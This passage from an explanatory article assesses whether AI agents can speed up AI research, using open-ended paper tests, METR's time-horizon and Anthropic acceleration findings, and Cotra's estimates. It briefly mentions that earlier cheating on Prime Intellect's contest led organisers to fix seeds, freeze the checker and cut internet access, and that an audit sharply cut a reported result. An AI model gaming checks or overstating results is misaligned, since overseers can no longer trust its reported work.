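Two further tests did not use a fixed score. In the first, researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers set out each paper's main research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute and model use to try to answer them. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both, the organisers report in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

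The agents handled the engineering well enough to write the code, run the experiments and produce complete papers. They also proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them within a day based on poor or artificial data and never changed course afterwards. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent. An AI reviewer built into the setup pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's Codex, showed the same failures.

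Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The organisers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, but say they included collaborators with other views. Still, ignoring strict page limits and leaving half the budget unspent are failures that don't depend much on a reviewer's taste.

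METR found a similar divide in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

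Models did worse when METR had them design evaluations of AI, which METR staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR itself used the slightly more favorable term "borderline-useful". Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

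Frontier work includes designing evaluations, as the Olmo team found with its tiny models. Prime Intellect's agents didn't have to do this because the contest supplied the loss, the target and the number of repeats. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap between these and easily scored tasks may not last.

### Measuring the effect inside Anthropic

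Benchmarks give only indirect evidence of how much agents speed up a lab. METR tried to measure the effect directly at Anthropic, which gave METR access to staff and internal data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and compute. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the overall acceleration was roughly twofold, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. The acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, because some of the evidence comes from models that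 Anthropic has not released.

Outsiders can't check METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. There are other possible causes. Anthropic's spending on compute has risen steeply, and in *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought says he thinks some of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, not from more research effort. METR's judgement still carries some weight, because METR saw the compute figures before reaching it.

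Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. In her account, capability grows through more training compute and through better methods:

**overall growth = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency**

If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally and compute growth stays the same, efficiency has to grow three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If efficiency used to contribute two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

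Researchers also need compute for experiments, so faster work alone doesn't speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally:

**rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)**

With experimental compute unchanged, increasing the rate two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic staff had informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra stresses that the right figure could be much higher or lower, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

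### Why paper-style scores can be too low as well as too high

The rejected papers and the doubling at Anthropic are easier to reconcile if most of a lab's work is engineering and measurable optimization. Suppose agents do half of the work 100 times as fast and are no help with the rest. The speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. A team could therefore work almost twice as fast with agents that can't do open-ended research. The organisers of the rejected-papers test use the same reasoning to argue that open-ended work will hold back any explosive progress. Both points are correct, but the possible speed-up matters more for judging what agents are worth to labs today.

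Cotra's tenfold figure is harder to reconcile with the tests. Even if agents took no time, a tenfold speed-up would require them to do 90% of the work. Researchers would have to fit choosing directions, judging odd results and checking the agents into the remaining tenth of their time. The estimate is too high unless Anthropic's internal models are much better than the public models in these tests, or researchers spend that little of their day on judgement.

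Much frontier work suits agents because software can measure improvements such as lower loss, faster GPU code, better use of chips and better data filters. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

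A paper-style score can miss this kind of value. A PaperBench agent has to rebuild a whole project alone from a written description. An engineer at a lab has working code and can correct the agent when it goes wrong, so an agent that completes only half of a replication could still save the engineer days. Short time limits also hide progress. Fable 5 made half of its step savings in the NanoGPT race after the first 24 hours, by which time an MLE-bench attempt would have ended.

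Paper-style scores can also be too high for reasons besides the academic nature of the tasks. An automatic score leaves out the time people spend checking. Epoch AI's researchers had to read everything that Sol and Fable 5 submitted, and an audit reduced the CIFAR-10 result by about two thirds. Prime Intellect reported no cheating in the August runs, but earlier trouble had already led it to fix the random seeds, freeze the checking program and shut off the internet. A lab would have to build similar safeguards for every kind of task it hands over to AI.

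These tests are larger than the older ones, but they are still tiny beside a frontier training run:

| Test or training run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| PostTrainBench, one attempt | 10 |
| MLE-bench, one attempt | 24 |
| NanoGPT race, Fable 5's best run | about 1,700 |
| InnovationEval, one agent | 3,000 |
| OpenRSI, largest planned task | 20,864 |
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2,788,000 |

OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark project with partners at several universities, plans tasks that include pre-training models with up to 2.5 billion parameters and making reinforcement learning problems for a much larger model. At the rate of failures in Llama 3's training, only about one in three attempts at OpenRSI's largest task would be unexpectedly interrupted. Tasks of this size may show whether an improvement survives a moderate increase in scale, but they can't test whether an agent can keep thousands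 of chips busy for two months or decide when to abandon a run that has already cost millions of dollars.

The lack of private data is a larger gap in these tests, and more compute won't fill it, because a benchmark that anyone can download can't include the data that labs buy. Agents in these tests work with public text or with data they generate themselves, and they never have to work out from users' complaints what the next model should learn.
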